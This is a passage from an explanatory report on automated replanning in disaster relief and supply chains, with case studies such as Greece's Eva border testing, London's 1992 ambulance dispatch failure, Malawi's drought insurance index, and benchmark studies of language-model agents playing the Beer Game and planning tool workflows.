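The arithmetic counts every day of delay as equally harmful. If A has a week's food in store and B has none, a two-day delay does far more harm in B, and the trucks should turn back on weaker evidence.

### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted to reopen to tourists during the COVID-19 pandemic but had far too few tests for everyone who arrived. From 6 August to 30 October, it used a system called Eva to choose which travellers to test, and Eva revised its decisions every day. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, describe how they designed Eva with the Greek government.

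Eva used reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program uses the results of earlier choices to improve later ones. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its origin, its point of entry, and its members' ages and genders. In August and September, Eva handled about 41,830 households and 5,400 tests a day at 40 ports of entry, enough to test about one arrival in six.

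#### From test results to estimates

Every day, Eva updated its estimate of how common infection was among each type of traveller, using test results from only the previous two weeks because the epidemic moved too fast for older ones to be of much use. A type was usually a country, but the software could separate Madrid, for example, from the rest of Spain if the city's results differed enough. Over the summer, results never differed enough by age or gender for it to separate travellers that way.

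Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw share of positive tests was very unreliable for countries that sent few visitors. Eva mixed that share with the average across all types:

Estimate = [S / (S + n)] × average + [n / (S + n)] × raw share

Here n is the number of tests of that type in two weeks, and S is a number fitted from the data that sets how strongly the average counts. If, for illustration, S is 300 and the average is 0.2 percent, a country with 1 positive in 100 tests has a raw share of 1 percent but an estimate of 0.4 percent. A country with 30 positives in 3,000 tests has the same raw share but an estimate of about 0.93 percent, because it has many more tests.

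This method also kept Eva's plans from changing too much when the data changed slightly. Bastani and colleagues tried gradient boosting, a popular and usually accurate alternative, on 67,154 records from late August, then added one invented positive case from one country. The estimate for a second, seemingly unrelated country fell by 81 percent, and the estimate for another rose by 504 percent. The second country's original estimate had been high enough to start a discussion about travel restrictions. A system that replans every day from estimates like these would keep changing its plan because of single test results.

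#### Exploring while results are late

Eva used most tests on types of traveller already known to be risky (exploitation) and some on types about which it had little data (exploration). If Greece had tested only the travellers with the highest estimated risk, after a few days it would have had no recent results from any other group and could have missed an outbreak in one of them. Some officials at first thought the exploratory tests wasteful, but the designers persuaded them with charts showing how uncertain the estimates were for rarely tested countries.

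Exploration was harder because laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results. Remote ports also lacked reliable internet, so Eva had to plan the whole day's tests each morning. An ordinary algorithm would keep sending tests to a country it was uncertain about until the first results came back, and might have used thousands by then. A relief planner would make the same mistake by sending a second convoy after forgetting about the food already on the road.

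Eva avoided this by counting tests as soon as it assigned them. If a type had an estimated infection rate of 0.2 percent, Eva recorded each test as 0.002 of a positive result and 0.998 of a negative one. The estimate stayed the same, but the uncertainty around it shrank, so the next test was more likely to go to another type.

Bastani and colleagues recomputed the allocation for 1 September with and without this step. The riskiest country in their comparison had 2.89 infections per 1,000 travellers and the safest had 0.54. Without the step, Eva would have tested more than half of arrivals from the safest country and about 30 percent of those from the riskiest. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the riskiest country and very few from the safest.

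#### What officials decided

Eva selected the travellers to test, and officials tracked its estimates and allocations on dashboards. Bastani and colleagues describe epidemiologists monitoring the trends rather than approving each day's list, so for testing these people were on the loop. Officials kept the larger decisions, such as which laboratories would serve which ports, which they chose after comparing designs produced by the optimiser. They also decided when to tighten the entry rules for a whole country. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where Bastani is a senior fellow, they based those decisions on Eva's information and their own considerations.

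The laboratory network was effectively fixed for the season because the team judged midsummer changes too expensive and risky. Eva could redirect tests each morning, but only within the network's capacity. The designers planned to use no more than 80 percent of each laboratory's capacity, which left room for disruptions.

#### How much Eva helped

Random testing is a fair comparison because Greece had originally proposed it, but it never ran alongside Eva. The team therefore estimated what random testing would have found with the same number of tests, a method called counterfactual analysis. They could do this because Eva's exploration had tested some travellers of every type, including the types that random testing would have picked more often.

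By this estimate, Eva caught about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have caught in August and September, and 1.36 times as many in the quieter weeks that followed. Random testing would have needed 85 percent more tests to match the August and September result. Penn LDI gives a ratio of up to four at peak travel times. That figure probably describes the best days, since the designers' figure for the two peak months is 1.85.

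A harder comparison for Eva is with policies that choose which travellers to test by the published cases, deaths or share of positive tests in their home country. These policies need much the same forms and data systems. In the peak months, Eva caught 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as they would have, and afterwards 1.09 to 1.14 times as many. Bastani and colleagues attribute the whole difference to learning from recent test results.

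Eva's developers also evaluated it, and they estimated the gains with a model, so the evidence is weaker than a trial that tested some travellers at random on the same days would have provided. Eva also missed most infections. Random testing of one arrival in six would find about one infected traveller in six, and 1.85 times that is still well under half. Even so, the review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* singles out Eva as an impressive national deployment in a field where it found that most studies tested their methods in simulations.

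Relief agencies should be careful about expecting similar results. Changing Eva's plan caused almost no disruption, because the travellers had not landed yet and no one had to turn a truck round. A poor allocation wasted only one day's tests, and laboratory results showed within two days how good each choice had been. An agency that sends food to the wrong town may not find out for weeks, or at all.

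### How a language-model agent replans

A language-model agent usually keeps its plan as text, often a list of steps. Its software adds each new message or tool result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next step or a new list. For the biscuits in Dubai, the model might replace "truck to the border" with "find a route through Azerbaijan".

An agent that can read messages has an advantage over an optimiser, which can use only information that someone has put into its model. For example, the optimiser's data may have no field for a message that a bridge is out but motorbikes can still cross. The agent can read the message and add a step to look for motorbikes.

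But the agent doesn't have to score plans in this cycle. Unless someone supplies an objective, it has no c for weighing money against delay and no λ for weighing a better plan against the disruption of changing course. It can write a sensible explanation for a new route without comparing that route with the old one, and a second run on the same news may produce a different list. The model may also fail to follow a freeze window written in its instructions. If engineers build the freeze into the booking tool, the tool will refuse the change whatever the model writes.

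Developers can supply an objective by giving the agent an optimiser as a tool. The agent turns the news into numbers, the optimiser compares the plans, and the agent acts on the result. This makes the comparison explicit, but the result depends on the numbers the agent enters. In the truck example, the decision depended on the probability that the report was true. If the agent reads "a report says the needs have reversed" and just enters the new needs, it treats the report as certain, and the trucks will turn back even if the report is probably false.

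## What goes wrong when the model or its data no longer match events?

Replanning helps only when the new information is roughly right and the model still fits the situation. One of these conditions failed in London in 1992, Malawi in 2016, Puerto Rico in 2017 and the online grocery trade in 2020. None of the software involved was a language-model agent. In London it chose which ambulances to send, in Malawi it determined whether an insurer paid, and in the other two cases it gave people information to act on.

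### London's ambulances

At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began to rely fully on a new computer-aided dispatch system. Ambulances reported their positions by radio, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the cab to report each stage of a job. The software used these reports to choose which ambulance to send to each incident, usually without human involvement.

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) explains that the service's software needed near-perfect information on where every vehicle was and whether it was free, but never had it. London had radio black spots, and the radio channels clogged when many crews came on duty at once. Crews sometimes pressed the wrong button under pressure or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. On launch day, 81 known faults were still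 open, and one of the two most serious was that the system misread crews' status messages.

The service had coped with these weaknesses for months by using the software semi-manually. Staff in three divisions worked with printed copies of each call, corrected vehicle records by hand and overrode the computer's suggestions when necessary. On 26 October managers removed the printed copies, rearranged the control room, separated the people choosing ambulances from those talking to crews, and merged the three divisions into one operation. Staff were now to use only the computer's choices. The inquiry team found that the software worked the same way before and during the failure, but after the changes staff could no longer easily correct its records.

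They coped while there were few calls. As incidents increased, one error led to another:

1. With wrong positions and statuses on file, the software sent several vehicles to one incident or passed over the nearest one.
2. Fewer vehicles appeared to be free, so it proposed more distant ones, and the calculation took longer.
3. If a crew's status messages had not arrived in the right order, the call went back on the waiting list, even though an ambulance had already gone.
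4. Inconsistencies produced "exception messages" for staff to resolve, and unresolved messages produced more messages. The growing lists slowed the computer and scrolled off the top of the screen.
5. People who were still waiting rang again. Average ringing time peaked at around ten minutes.
6. Frustrated crews may then have pressed more buttons out of order or taken other vehicles, which put more errors into the records.

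Some simple arithmetic shows why such a loop can start suddenly. Suppose each task reaching the control room creates r further tasks on average, because a message goes unresolved or a patient rings back. As long as r is below 1, 100 original tasks become

100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 / (1 − r)

tasks in total. If r is 0.2, staff have 125 tasks to deal with. If r is 0.8, they have 500, and at 1 or above the work never ends. These values are only illustrative, but r rises as staff fall behind, so a control room can go from coping to collapse without any unusual number of emergencies.

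Two attempts to relieve the pressure probably made things worse. At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Crews also had instructions to keep voice radio to a minimum, which let more data messages through but meant that nobody was talking to the crews and correcting wrong allocations.

Most of the apparent surge in calls during the two days after the launch came from the system's failure. The inquiry team found that the service carried fewer patients on each day than its daily average for October, and that the number of calls was only 6 percent above average after adjusting for the extra repeat calls. Two days after the launch, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" caused the breakdown of the £1.5 million system (Hansard, 1992), and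 the service's managers also suggested that the two days had been unusually busy. A program that forecast demand from the raw number of calls would have mistaken the surge for a rise in emergencies.

The Independent reported that calls disappeared and that some ambulances took several hours to arrive. The chairman of the ambulance board resigned when the inquiry report came out. It is less clear whether the delays killed anyone. Press reports suggested that there might have been 20 deaths, and a health workers' union said the computer had led directly to patients dying. According to the inquiry report, only a coroner's court could decide that, and coroners had not blamed the service in any of the 26 cases they had considered since November 1991. No official finding supports the figure of 20, but the delays may still have caused deaths.

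On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to its semi-manual methods, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer locked up because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle. The backup server did not take over, and there was no sign that anyone had tested it with the printers then in use. Staff replayed the call recordings to check that they had missed nobody, and changed to pen and paper.

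This complete crash caused much less disruption than the two days in October when, in the inquiry team's judgement, the computer had done what its designers intended. It helped that the crash came at a quiet hour and that the frozen screens made the failure obvious. In October, staff had to find out which of the system's records were wrong while it continued to produce allocations.

### Malawi's maize

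In 2015 the Government of Malawi paid about US$4.7 million to insure the coming growing season against drought. It bought the policy from the insurance arm of African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pools several countries' risks. The policy used a trigger, like the one that released flood money in Bangladesh, but its index took more steps to calculate.

The insurer's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite estimates of rainfall to work out whether a chosen crop got the water it needed. It combines any shortfall with fixed data on people's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected, then converts that number into the cost of helping them. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi would receive money if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that helping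 them would cost more than US$58.58 million. The payout would be a share of the cost above that threshold, up to US$30 million.

The president declared a drought emergency in April 2016, and in May a national assessment found that 6.5 million people would need food assistance. The model estimated 20,594, less than a sixtieth of the threshold, and placed all of them in two central districts, while field studies found that the south was worst affected.

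The main cause was one setting in the model, which assumed that maize takes 120 to 140 days to mature when farmers had been switching to a variety that takes 90, according to the insurer's explanation in Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated*. Researchers at Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources put the faster variety at 60 percent of the maize planted. A crop with another 30 to 50 days to grow may recover from a dry spell if rain comes later, but the faster maize did not have that extra time. Correcting the setting raised the estimate to about 2 million people, nearly a hundred times the first figure.

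An earlier check by the insurer had suggested that changing the maize type would raise the number without triggering a payout. Reeves also cites an interim analysis in which the insurer attributed the mistake to the team's focus on making the model match past droughts. If farmers mostly planted slower-growing maize in those years, a good match could not have revealed the problem.

Malawi had planned on receiving any payout in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. The insurer announced a payout of US$8.1 million in November, and the money arrived in January 2017, eight months late. It equalled about 2 percent of the US$395 million the government expected the whole response to cost. The insurance was never meant to pay for most of a response, and the delay removed its main value, which was early funding.

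The critics and the insurer disagree about how the correction happened. African Risk Capacity says it recognised the discrepancy immediately, began a technical review and commissioned an independent household survey. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that the insurer had refused the government's request for a review and that the government therefore had to take its case to the insurer's board. In September 2016 a Malawian newspaper quoted a minister as saying the two sides had agreed on US$4 million, which Reeves takes as a sign of bargaining. The insurer denies negotiating and attributes the payout to the corrected data alone.

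This dispute is partly about words. The corrected index did cross the threshold, as the insurer claims. But the insurer also says it corrected the crop setting after the harvest had failed, and that its members then voted to approve the change to the policy. So the rule produced the payout only after people had decided to change one of its inputs.

African Risk Capacity argues that the model worked as designed once it had accurate data. Reeves replies that it left out food prices, damage from earlier droughts and floods, and the stage of growth at which a dry spell struck. Even the corrected figure was less than a third of the number of people who needed food. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, as Reeves acknowledges, so the gap doesn't show how large the remaining error was, but it is a reason to check for errors besides the one involving maize.

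#### Basis risk in practice

Malawi's policy is an example of basis risk, since its index missed a real disaster. The insurer had told Reeves that it did not expect basis risk to be an issue at the national level, presumably because local errors tend to cancel out across a country. That does not happen when the same wrong crop setting is applied everywhere.

National averages can also create basis risk. Before this policy, Malawi had bought four years of drought protection based on a national average index, and it never paid out despite droughts. Suppose half the country gets 60 percent of its normal rain and the other half gets 120 percent. The average is 90 percent, so a policy that pays only below 80 percent would pay nothing, even though half the farmers may have lost their crop.

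The same insurer did better after the Sahel drought of 2014. It paid US$26.3 million to Senegal, Niger and Mauritania, which had paid US$8 million in premiums, and it reports that the model's results closely matched what happened. The Malawi case therefore shows that a government can't tell from another country's good result whether its own settings are right, not that such indexes are useless.

Reeves wants a reserve fund and a review process for cases where the index clearly misses a real crisis. The argument against this is that an index protects the insurer partly because the insured government can't influence it. If governments could reopen the result after a bad season, each would have a reason to claim the model was wrong. The German government, one of the insurer's main backers, publicly opposed any precedent for negotiating payouts. But without a review, a government with good evidence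 of an error has no reliable way to get it corrected. The insurer has since added checks on each country's inputs before the season starts, which avoids part of this conflict because nobody yet knows who would gain from a change.

### Puerto Rico's containers

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, leaving all 3.7 million residents without electricity and 95 percent of cell towers out of service. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shipped food and water from Florida and tracked the containers in a database. People made the decisions, and the database was supposed to show them what supplies they had and where.

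FEMA lost track of about 38 percent of its shipments to the island, according to *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. These 4,462 shipments held goods worth an estimated US$257 million, nearly all meals and water.

FEMA's database failed to track relief shipments to Puerto Rico for several reasons. Headquarters entered some orders late or not at all, so staff at the Florida port often learned what was coming only when it arrived. The shipping contractor broke the seals on containers, repacked the goods to save space and labelled them only as "relief supplies". GPS units were supposed to record each arrival automatically, but FEMA had GPS data for only 3.4 percent of shipments within Puerto Rico. Stacking the containers blocked the signal, so containers could be hardest to track in a crowded yard,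 where staff most needed to know what they had.

In January 2018 FEMA changed the final location of 2,402 shipments in the database to an "unknown" staging area. Officials believed the goods had reached the island but could not say where they had gone. The auditors also found signs that about 1,000 containers had never left the Florida port. When they asked for delivery papers for a random sample of 90 shipments, FEMA had none for 86.

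FEMA later sorted through more than 3,000 containers around the island and reported that only 19 containers of meals and water, worth US$303,000, remained missing. The records were too poor for the auditors to confirm how much had been lost, but the delays are clearer. Goods that did reach the Puerto Rican government's distribution sites took 69 days on average, including about 48 days sitting on the island in FEMA's custody. In the auditors' survey of the island's towns, 12 of the 30 that answered the question reported significant problems with expired food.

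A better optimiser would not have solved this. Suppose ten water containers were marked "unknown". If the optimiser counted them as lost, it would order ten more through a port that was already overflowing, but if it counted them as delivered, it might send nothing to towns that had no water. Someone had to open containers and count what was inside before any program could choose between these plans.

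Even a correct count of boxes could mislead. When FEMA ran short of ration packs, it sent snack boxes, some containing biscuits and candy, and recorded them as meals. Puerto Rican officials counted roughly 12 of those boxes as one meal, and the two sides took about four months to agree on a conversion. Until then, by the officials' count, a program using FEMA's records would have overstated the food in the snack boxes about twelvefold, even if the records gave every container's location correctly.

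### Instacart's shelves

The tracking database in Puerto Rico kept poor records of current events. Instacart, a grocery delivery company in North America, had good records, but conditions had changed since they were made. Its shoppers pick groceries from store shelves for customers who order online. According to Instacart, its software gives each product in each store a score between 0 and 1, the probability that a shopper will find it there. VentureBeat reports that the model considers the time, the day of the week and product details.

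In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, people began to buy in bulk. The average order grew by over 35 percent in a month, and Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, a company interview, puts the number of orders at 500 percent above the previous year's. A shelf that was usually full on a Tuesday morning might now be empty. Fortune (2020) reports that from mid-March the accuracy of a metric for how many items shoppers found fell from 93 percent to 61 percent.

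That is a large drop, but it is unclear what was measured. VentureBeat reports that the share of ordered items that shoppers found fell by nearly 30 percent at the beginning of March. If both reports refer to the same metric, some of the fall reflects empty shelves rather than bad predictions. Instacart confirms that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened because the model couldn't keep up with changing stocks, but it gives no figure for the gap.

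Engineers saw the metric fall and realized they had to retrain the model on newer data. They also built a tool that let retailers limit how many of an item each customer could order. The error left customers with missing groceries and some annoyance. The company could find the problem quickly because every shopping trip showed whether the prediction had been right.

### Which errors does faster replanning correct?

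Engineers often respond to a changing situation by making software replan more often. Whether that helps depends on the kind of error.

| Type of failure | Clearest case | Effect of replanning more often | How people can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | Puerto Rico | Helps only if new data arrive between plans | Count the stock; phone the site |
| Wrong fixed assumption | Malawi | None; each new plan repeats the error | Compare the model's output with a field survey |
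| Distribution shift | Instacart | Helps if the model also learns from recent results | Track the accuracy of its predictions |
| Self-reinforcing feedback | London | Usually makes it worse | Track repeat calls and messages per incident |
| False reports by people with a stake | London, suspected only | Makes it worse if the software acts before anyone checks | Verify a sample independently |

If warehouses report their stock once a day, a program that replans every ten minutes will use the same stock figures 144 times. The extra runs can still respond to other news, such as a closed road, but they also increase the risk of plan nervousness (frequent, disruptive changes to the plan). An agency in that position would gain more from a second daily stock report than from a faster computer.

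Malawi's maize problem also began with a change in the world, but it differed from distribution shift because the outdated information was a growing period that people had typed in. Instacart's model had learned patterns from data, so engineers could retrain it on newer data. New rainfall data could not correct the growing period in Malawi, so someone had to ask farmers what they had planted.

Even a retrained model can lag behind events, because its data may include results from before the change. Suppose a model estimates availability from the past two weeks, the window Eva used for test results at the Greek border. If the share of shoppers who find an item suddenly drops from 90 percent to 50 percent, the two-week average a week later is still 70 percent. A three-day window would catch up sooner, but each estimate would use far fewer results and fluctuate more.

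In London, each allocation made from bad records could send another vehicle to the wrong place and add to the messages waiting for staff. Faster allocation would have produced these errors sooner, unless people could also correct the records faster. Semi-manual dispatch was slower but worked better with the same software, because crews and stations could correct mistakes by talking.

The evidence for false reports is weak. London's managers repeatedly blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry team found no direct evidence of this, but judged from circumstantial evidence that a few crews probably did withhold status reports to confuse the system. It considered this likely no greater a problem than faulty transmission. The managers also had a motive to blame crews, since sabotage would have excused their decision to launch.

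Aid gives people strong reasons to misreport need. A district official who expects to receive half of what he asks for may double the request, and an armed group may exaggerate the number of people in an area it controls. If an AI planner redirects food within an hour of each report, whoever exaggerates first benefits. Checking every report would delay food for honest people in urgent need, so an agency can instead check the reports that would move the most food and act on the rest.

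### The risk of collecting better data

Better information about people and their locations would reduce several of these errors, but collecting it can put those people in danger. Bir (2026), in *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households*, reports that on 14 May 2026 intruders broke into a WFP application that Palestinians use to register for food and cash. They gained access to data on about 600,000 households in Gaza, including names, identity and mobile numbers, and locations. WFP told aid recipients on 31 May, and the news became public in June.

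An anonymous whistleblower told the news site The New Humanitarian that, two days before the breach, an outside expert had warned WFP of weaknesses in the application. By 4 June nobody had claimed responsibility. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026), a joint statement by civil society groups and experts, condemns the attack and calls on WFP to protect the people affected.

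In a war zone, a list linking names to phone numbers and places could help someone find and harm the people on it. Those people can change their phone numbers, but they can't easily change their identities or move to safety. Much of this detail is unnecessary for planning deliveries. A program that sends flour to districts needs to know how many people are in each one, while names and identity numbers are used to verify registration and make payments. Keeping the two sets of data apart would limit what an intruder into the planning system could learn, though the registration list would still need its own protection. If households stop updating their details because they fear another breach, the planners' counts will also become less accurate.

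## How reliable are language-model agents at planning relief and running supply chains?

The dispatch software in London and the drought index in Malawi followed rules written by people, so the same input should have produced the same output every time. A language-model agent can give different answers to identical questions, so one good plan is weak evidence that the next will be good. Researchers have studied this problem in simulations and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), not in live relief operations.

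### A supply chain run by agents

The Beer Game is a management-school exercise from the 1960s. Four players each run one stage of a beer supply chain, from the factory through the distributor and wholesaler to the retailer. Each week, they choose only how many cases to order from the next stage up. An order takes a week to arrive and a shipment takes two. A case in stock costs its owner 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other.

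In the standard version of the Beer Game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. This one change sends many human teams from shortage to glut. Players who run short order more, forget the cases already on their way, and order more again. The swings in orders grow from customer to factory, which is called the bullwhip effect. A relief chain has a similar structure, with a local partner drawing on a warehouse, the warehouse on a port, and the port on a supplier abroad.

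In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a separate language-model agent. Every week, a program sent each agent its stock, its backlog, the latest incoming order, and its own last order and delivery, and the agent replied with an order quantity. The agents acted alone, and nobody approved their orders. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

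In a 20-week game, the paper's best language-model set-up had an average cost of 652, about 80 percent below the student average of 3,207. The paper's text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, a small model with openly available weights, but the detailed results list it under another small model, Qwen2.5 3B. The result is strong in either case, since the best of the 11 student teams had a cost of 695.5.

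The student average is easy for the other models to beat, however, because a few teams with very high costs pull it up. The median team's cost was 1,735. Unmodified GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, a third less than the student average, but seven of the 11 teams spent less than that.

Reliability is easier to judge in the 25-week game because mistakes have more time to grow. Spread here means the standard deviation divided by the average.

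| Who placed the orders | Average cost | Highest cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, 30 runs | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 30 runs | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Six student teams | 6,239 | 14,755 | 90% |

The students' figures come from the six costs that Long and colleagues list, although they report the average as 6,739. They excluded a seventh team, with a cost of 79,878.5, as an anomaly, which makes the human results look better.

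The human teams varied more than the agents did, and two of the six teams did worse than any of the 90 agent runs. But the teams were made up of different people, whereas every run of a given model used the same program, demand and instructions. Even so, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. A company with hundreds of warehouses may be able to tolerate that variation, since good and bad runs offset each other. An agency responds to a particular flood only once, so the people waiting for food depend on the result of a single run.

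### Agent bullwhip

To see where the differences came from, Long and colleagues compared the orders of Qwen-3 4B across its 30 runs. In week 15 the retailers in the different runs ordered almost the same amount. The wholesalers' orders differed more, and those of the distributors and factories differed most. The researchers call this growth of run-to-run differences "agent bullwhip" and measure it with a ratio:

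Ψ(k, t) = Var[order of stage k in week t] / Var[order of stage k − 1 in week t]

Both variances measure how much orders for the same week differ across repeated runs. Suppose the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three runs, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The wholesaler's orders are four times as far apart, so the ratio of the variances is 16. A ratio above 1 means the differences between runs increased up the chain.

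The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings in orders from week to week within one game. A fixed formula can cause large swings that repeat exactly in every run, so a manager could at least plan for them. Agent bullwhip makes orders hard to predict even for someone who has watched the same agents handle the same demand before.

The differences between runs also grew over time at a single stage. If an agent orders 12 cases in one run and 8 in another, the two runs have different stocks and backlogs by the following week. The agent then bases its next order on different conditions in each run, and the runs move further apart.

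In a further test, customers bought exactly four cases every week in every run, but the orders still became more spread out further up the chain and over time, so changes in customer demand were not the cause.

A simplified model of a supply chain explains why small errors travel so far. Each stage moves its forecast a fraction *a* of the way towards the latest order it receives, and it aims to have *m* weeks of forecast demand in stock or on the way. Take *a* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, and suppose the retailer orders 10 cases too many:

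1. The wholesaler has to replace those 10 cases. Its forecast also rises by 2 cases a week, so its target for three weeks rises by 6, and it orders 16 extra cases.
2. The distributor replaces 16 cases and raises its own target by 9.6, so it orders about 26 extra.
3. By the same reasoning, the factory starts about 41 extra cases.

All of them cut back later, which produces a second swing in the opposite direction. If every stage also makes random errors of its own, with variance σ², the run-to-run variance at stage *k* is at least

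2σ² × (1 + G + G² + … + G^(k−1)), where G = 1 + 2ma + 2m²a² / (2 − a).

With the values above, G is 2.6, and the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's. The formula shows that any chain that reacts to orders in roughly this way will magnify its agents' inconsistency, though Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow it.

### Why voting did not help

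A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The runs still diverged, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

Voting works when a model is usually right and sometimes wrong. In the Beer Game, the agents' usual answer was poor because they overreacted to backlogs and neglected cases of beer already on the way, so a hundred samples mostly repeat that mistake. Voting can also leave a little variation in each order, which the supply chain then magnifies. If a relief agency runs its planning agent ten times and the plans agree, it has learned that the agent is consistent on that question, but all ten plans may share the same error.

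### Budget caps and further training

A fixed budget for each agent did help. In the 20-week game, it cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B. An agent that runs out of stock and panics cannot pay for a huge order, so the surge in orders does not reach the factory.

The cap had a larger effect on Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks. Average cost fell by 22 percent, the spread fell from 26 to 12 percent, and the cost of the worst run fell by 45 percent. The cap required no training, and it would work with models whose inner workings the buyer cannot change.

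A spending cap is harder to set in a real emergency, though. In that experiment the researchers capped spending at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had written it into the game. After an earthquake nobody knows the total. If an agency bases the cap on last year's needs and this year's are five times as high, the cap will block purchases that people need to survive. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit can stop an agent from responding to a real shock.

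They also trained Qwen-3 4B further with group relative policy optimisation. The model played several games with randomly generated demand. The training program compared the games' costs and adjusted the model to make choices from the lower-cost games more likely. The researchers trained one model on all four positions, then put a copy at each position, where it saw only local information.

After this training, the average cost in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, the spread from 26 to 13 percent, and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. Much of the instability therefore came from using a general-purpose model for a job it had not practised. It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because the researchers tested the trained model on only one demand pattern, a step from four cases to eight, and did not include disruptions such as a closed port or a lost shipment.

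Training a separate model for each stage, on that stage's own costs, gave worse results than no training at all. Long and colleagues blame the lack of system-wide cost information. But each agent's own later costs were also the reward that worked best in their successful training, so the problem may instead have been that the separate models had no experience of the other three positions. Relief agents could fail in the same way if WFP, a haulage firm and a local partner each trained one on private records and then connected them. Pooling those records might solve the problem, but the partners may have good reasons not to share them.

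#### Instructions and shared information

Giving the agents more information did not always improve their orders. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of purchase history and an analysis of how it fluctuated helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone.

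The wording of the goal also affected costs. When the researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which describes the same costs more precisely, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 percent. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but their detailed results show that costs rose 22 percent for GPT-5 mini, from 2,142 to 2,620, and 70 percent for the small Qwen model, from 728 to 1,236. Staff would naturally edit an agent's instructions during an emergency, and could change its performance without noticing, so an agency would need to test the new wording first.

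All these results come from a game with one product, no trucks and no roads. In the game, a missing case costs only twice as much as a spare one, but in a relief operation a food shortage can kill a child. Agents that do well in the game might therefore keep far too little stock for relief work.

### Can agents plan a disaster workflow?

Relief staff also have to turn a vague request into a series of technical steps. To find out which neighbourhoods a storm will flood, for example, an analyst may convert rainfall data, forecast the rain, run a flood model on the forecast and feed the flood depths into a traffic model. Each step depends on correct output from the one before.

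*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can plan how to use tools in disaster response. Its 233 tasks draw on 26 tools for jobs such as assessing building damage, forecasting rain and finding place names in text. GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, and specialists in remote sensing and disaster management checked them twice. Given a task and the tool descriptions, each model wrote a plan that named the tool, inputs and outputs for every step. A plan counted as correct only if every detail matched the reference plan.

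The researchers tested 14 models in March and April 2026, prompting each in five ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 73.39 percent, when it generated several candidate plans and judged them as it went. It scored 72.53 percent, two tasks fewer, with a simpler prompt that asked it to reason before answering. With their best prompts, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both scored 65.67 percent. The weakest model scored 3.86 percent with one of the prompts.

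Under four of the five prompting methods, the most common first error was choosing the wrong tool. Many of the tools sound alike. One detects objects in fog and another in low light, and a tool that finds anomalies in forests isn't useful in a city. Most of the other failures began when a model chose a suitable tool but gave it the wrong input or named the wrong output. With the plainest prompt, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right tools in the right order for 61 percent of tasks, but only 39 percent of its plans were fully correct.

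Asking a model to reason at length sometimes lowered its score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.94 percent when it answered directly and 36.05 percent when it first wrote out its reasoning, because the free text interfered with the strict format of the plan. Engineers can fix this fault, but they have to look for it.

Exact matching is strict and may reject a plan that would have worked, but the test was easy in other ways. Nobody executed the plans, so the models never had to deal with a crashed tool, a satellite image covered in cloud, or a road that closed halfway through. *DisasterBench* measures whether a model can write a plan but does not test replanning. Chen and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so their scores don't measure the run-to-run differences that were so large in the Beer Game.

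Some developers try to avoid input errors by giving the model less to do. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a search-and-rescue prototype in which language-model agents interpret a spoken command, while conventional programs calculate positions and move the drones. An operator previews and approves each flight. The design seems sensible, but the paper gives no error rates for it.

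### How errors compound

Longer plans have more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from errors, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent per step, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60 percent of the time. For the whole plan to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

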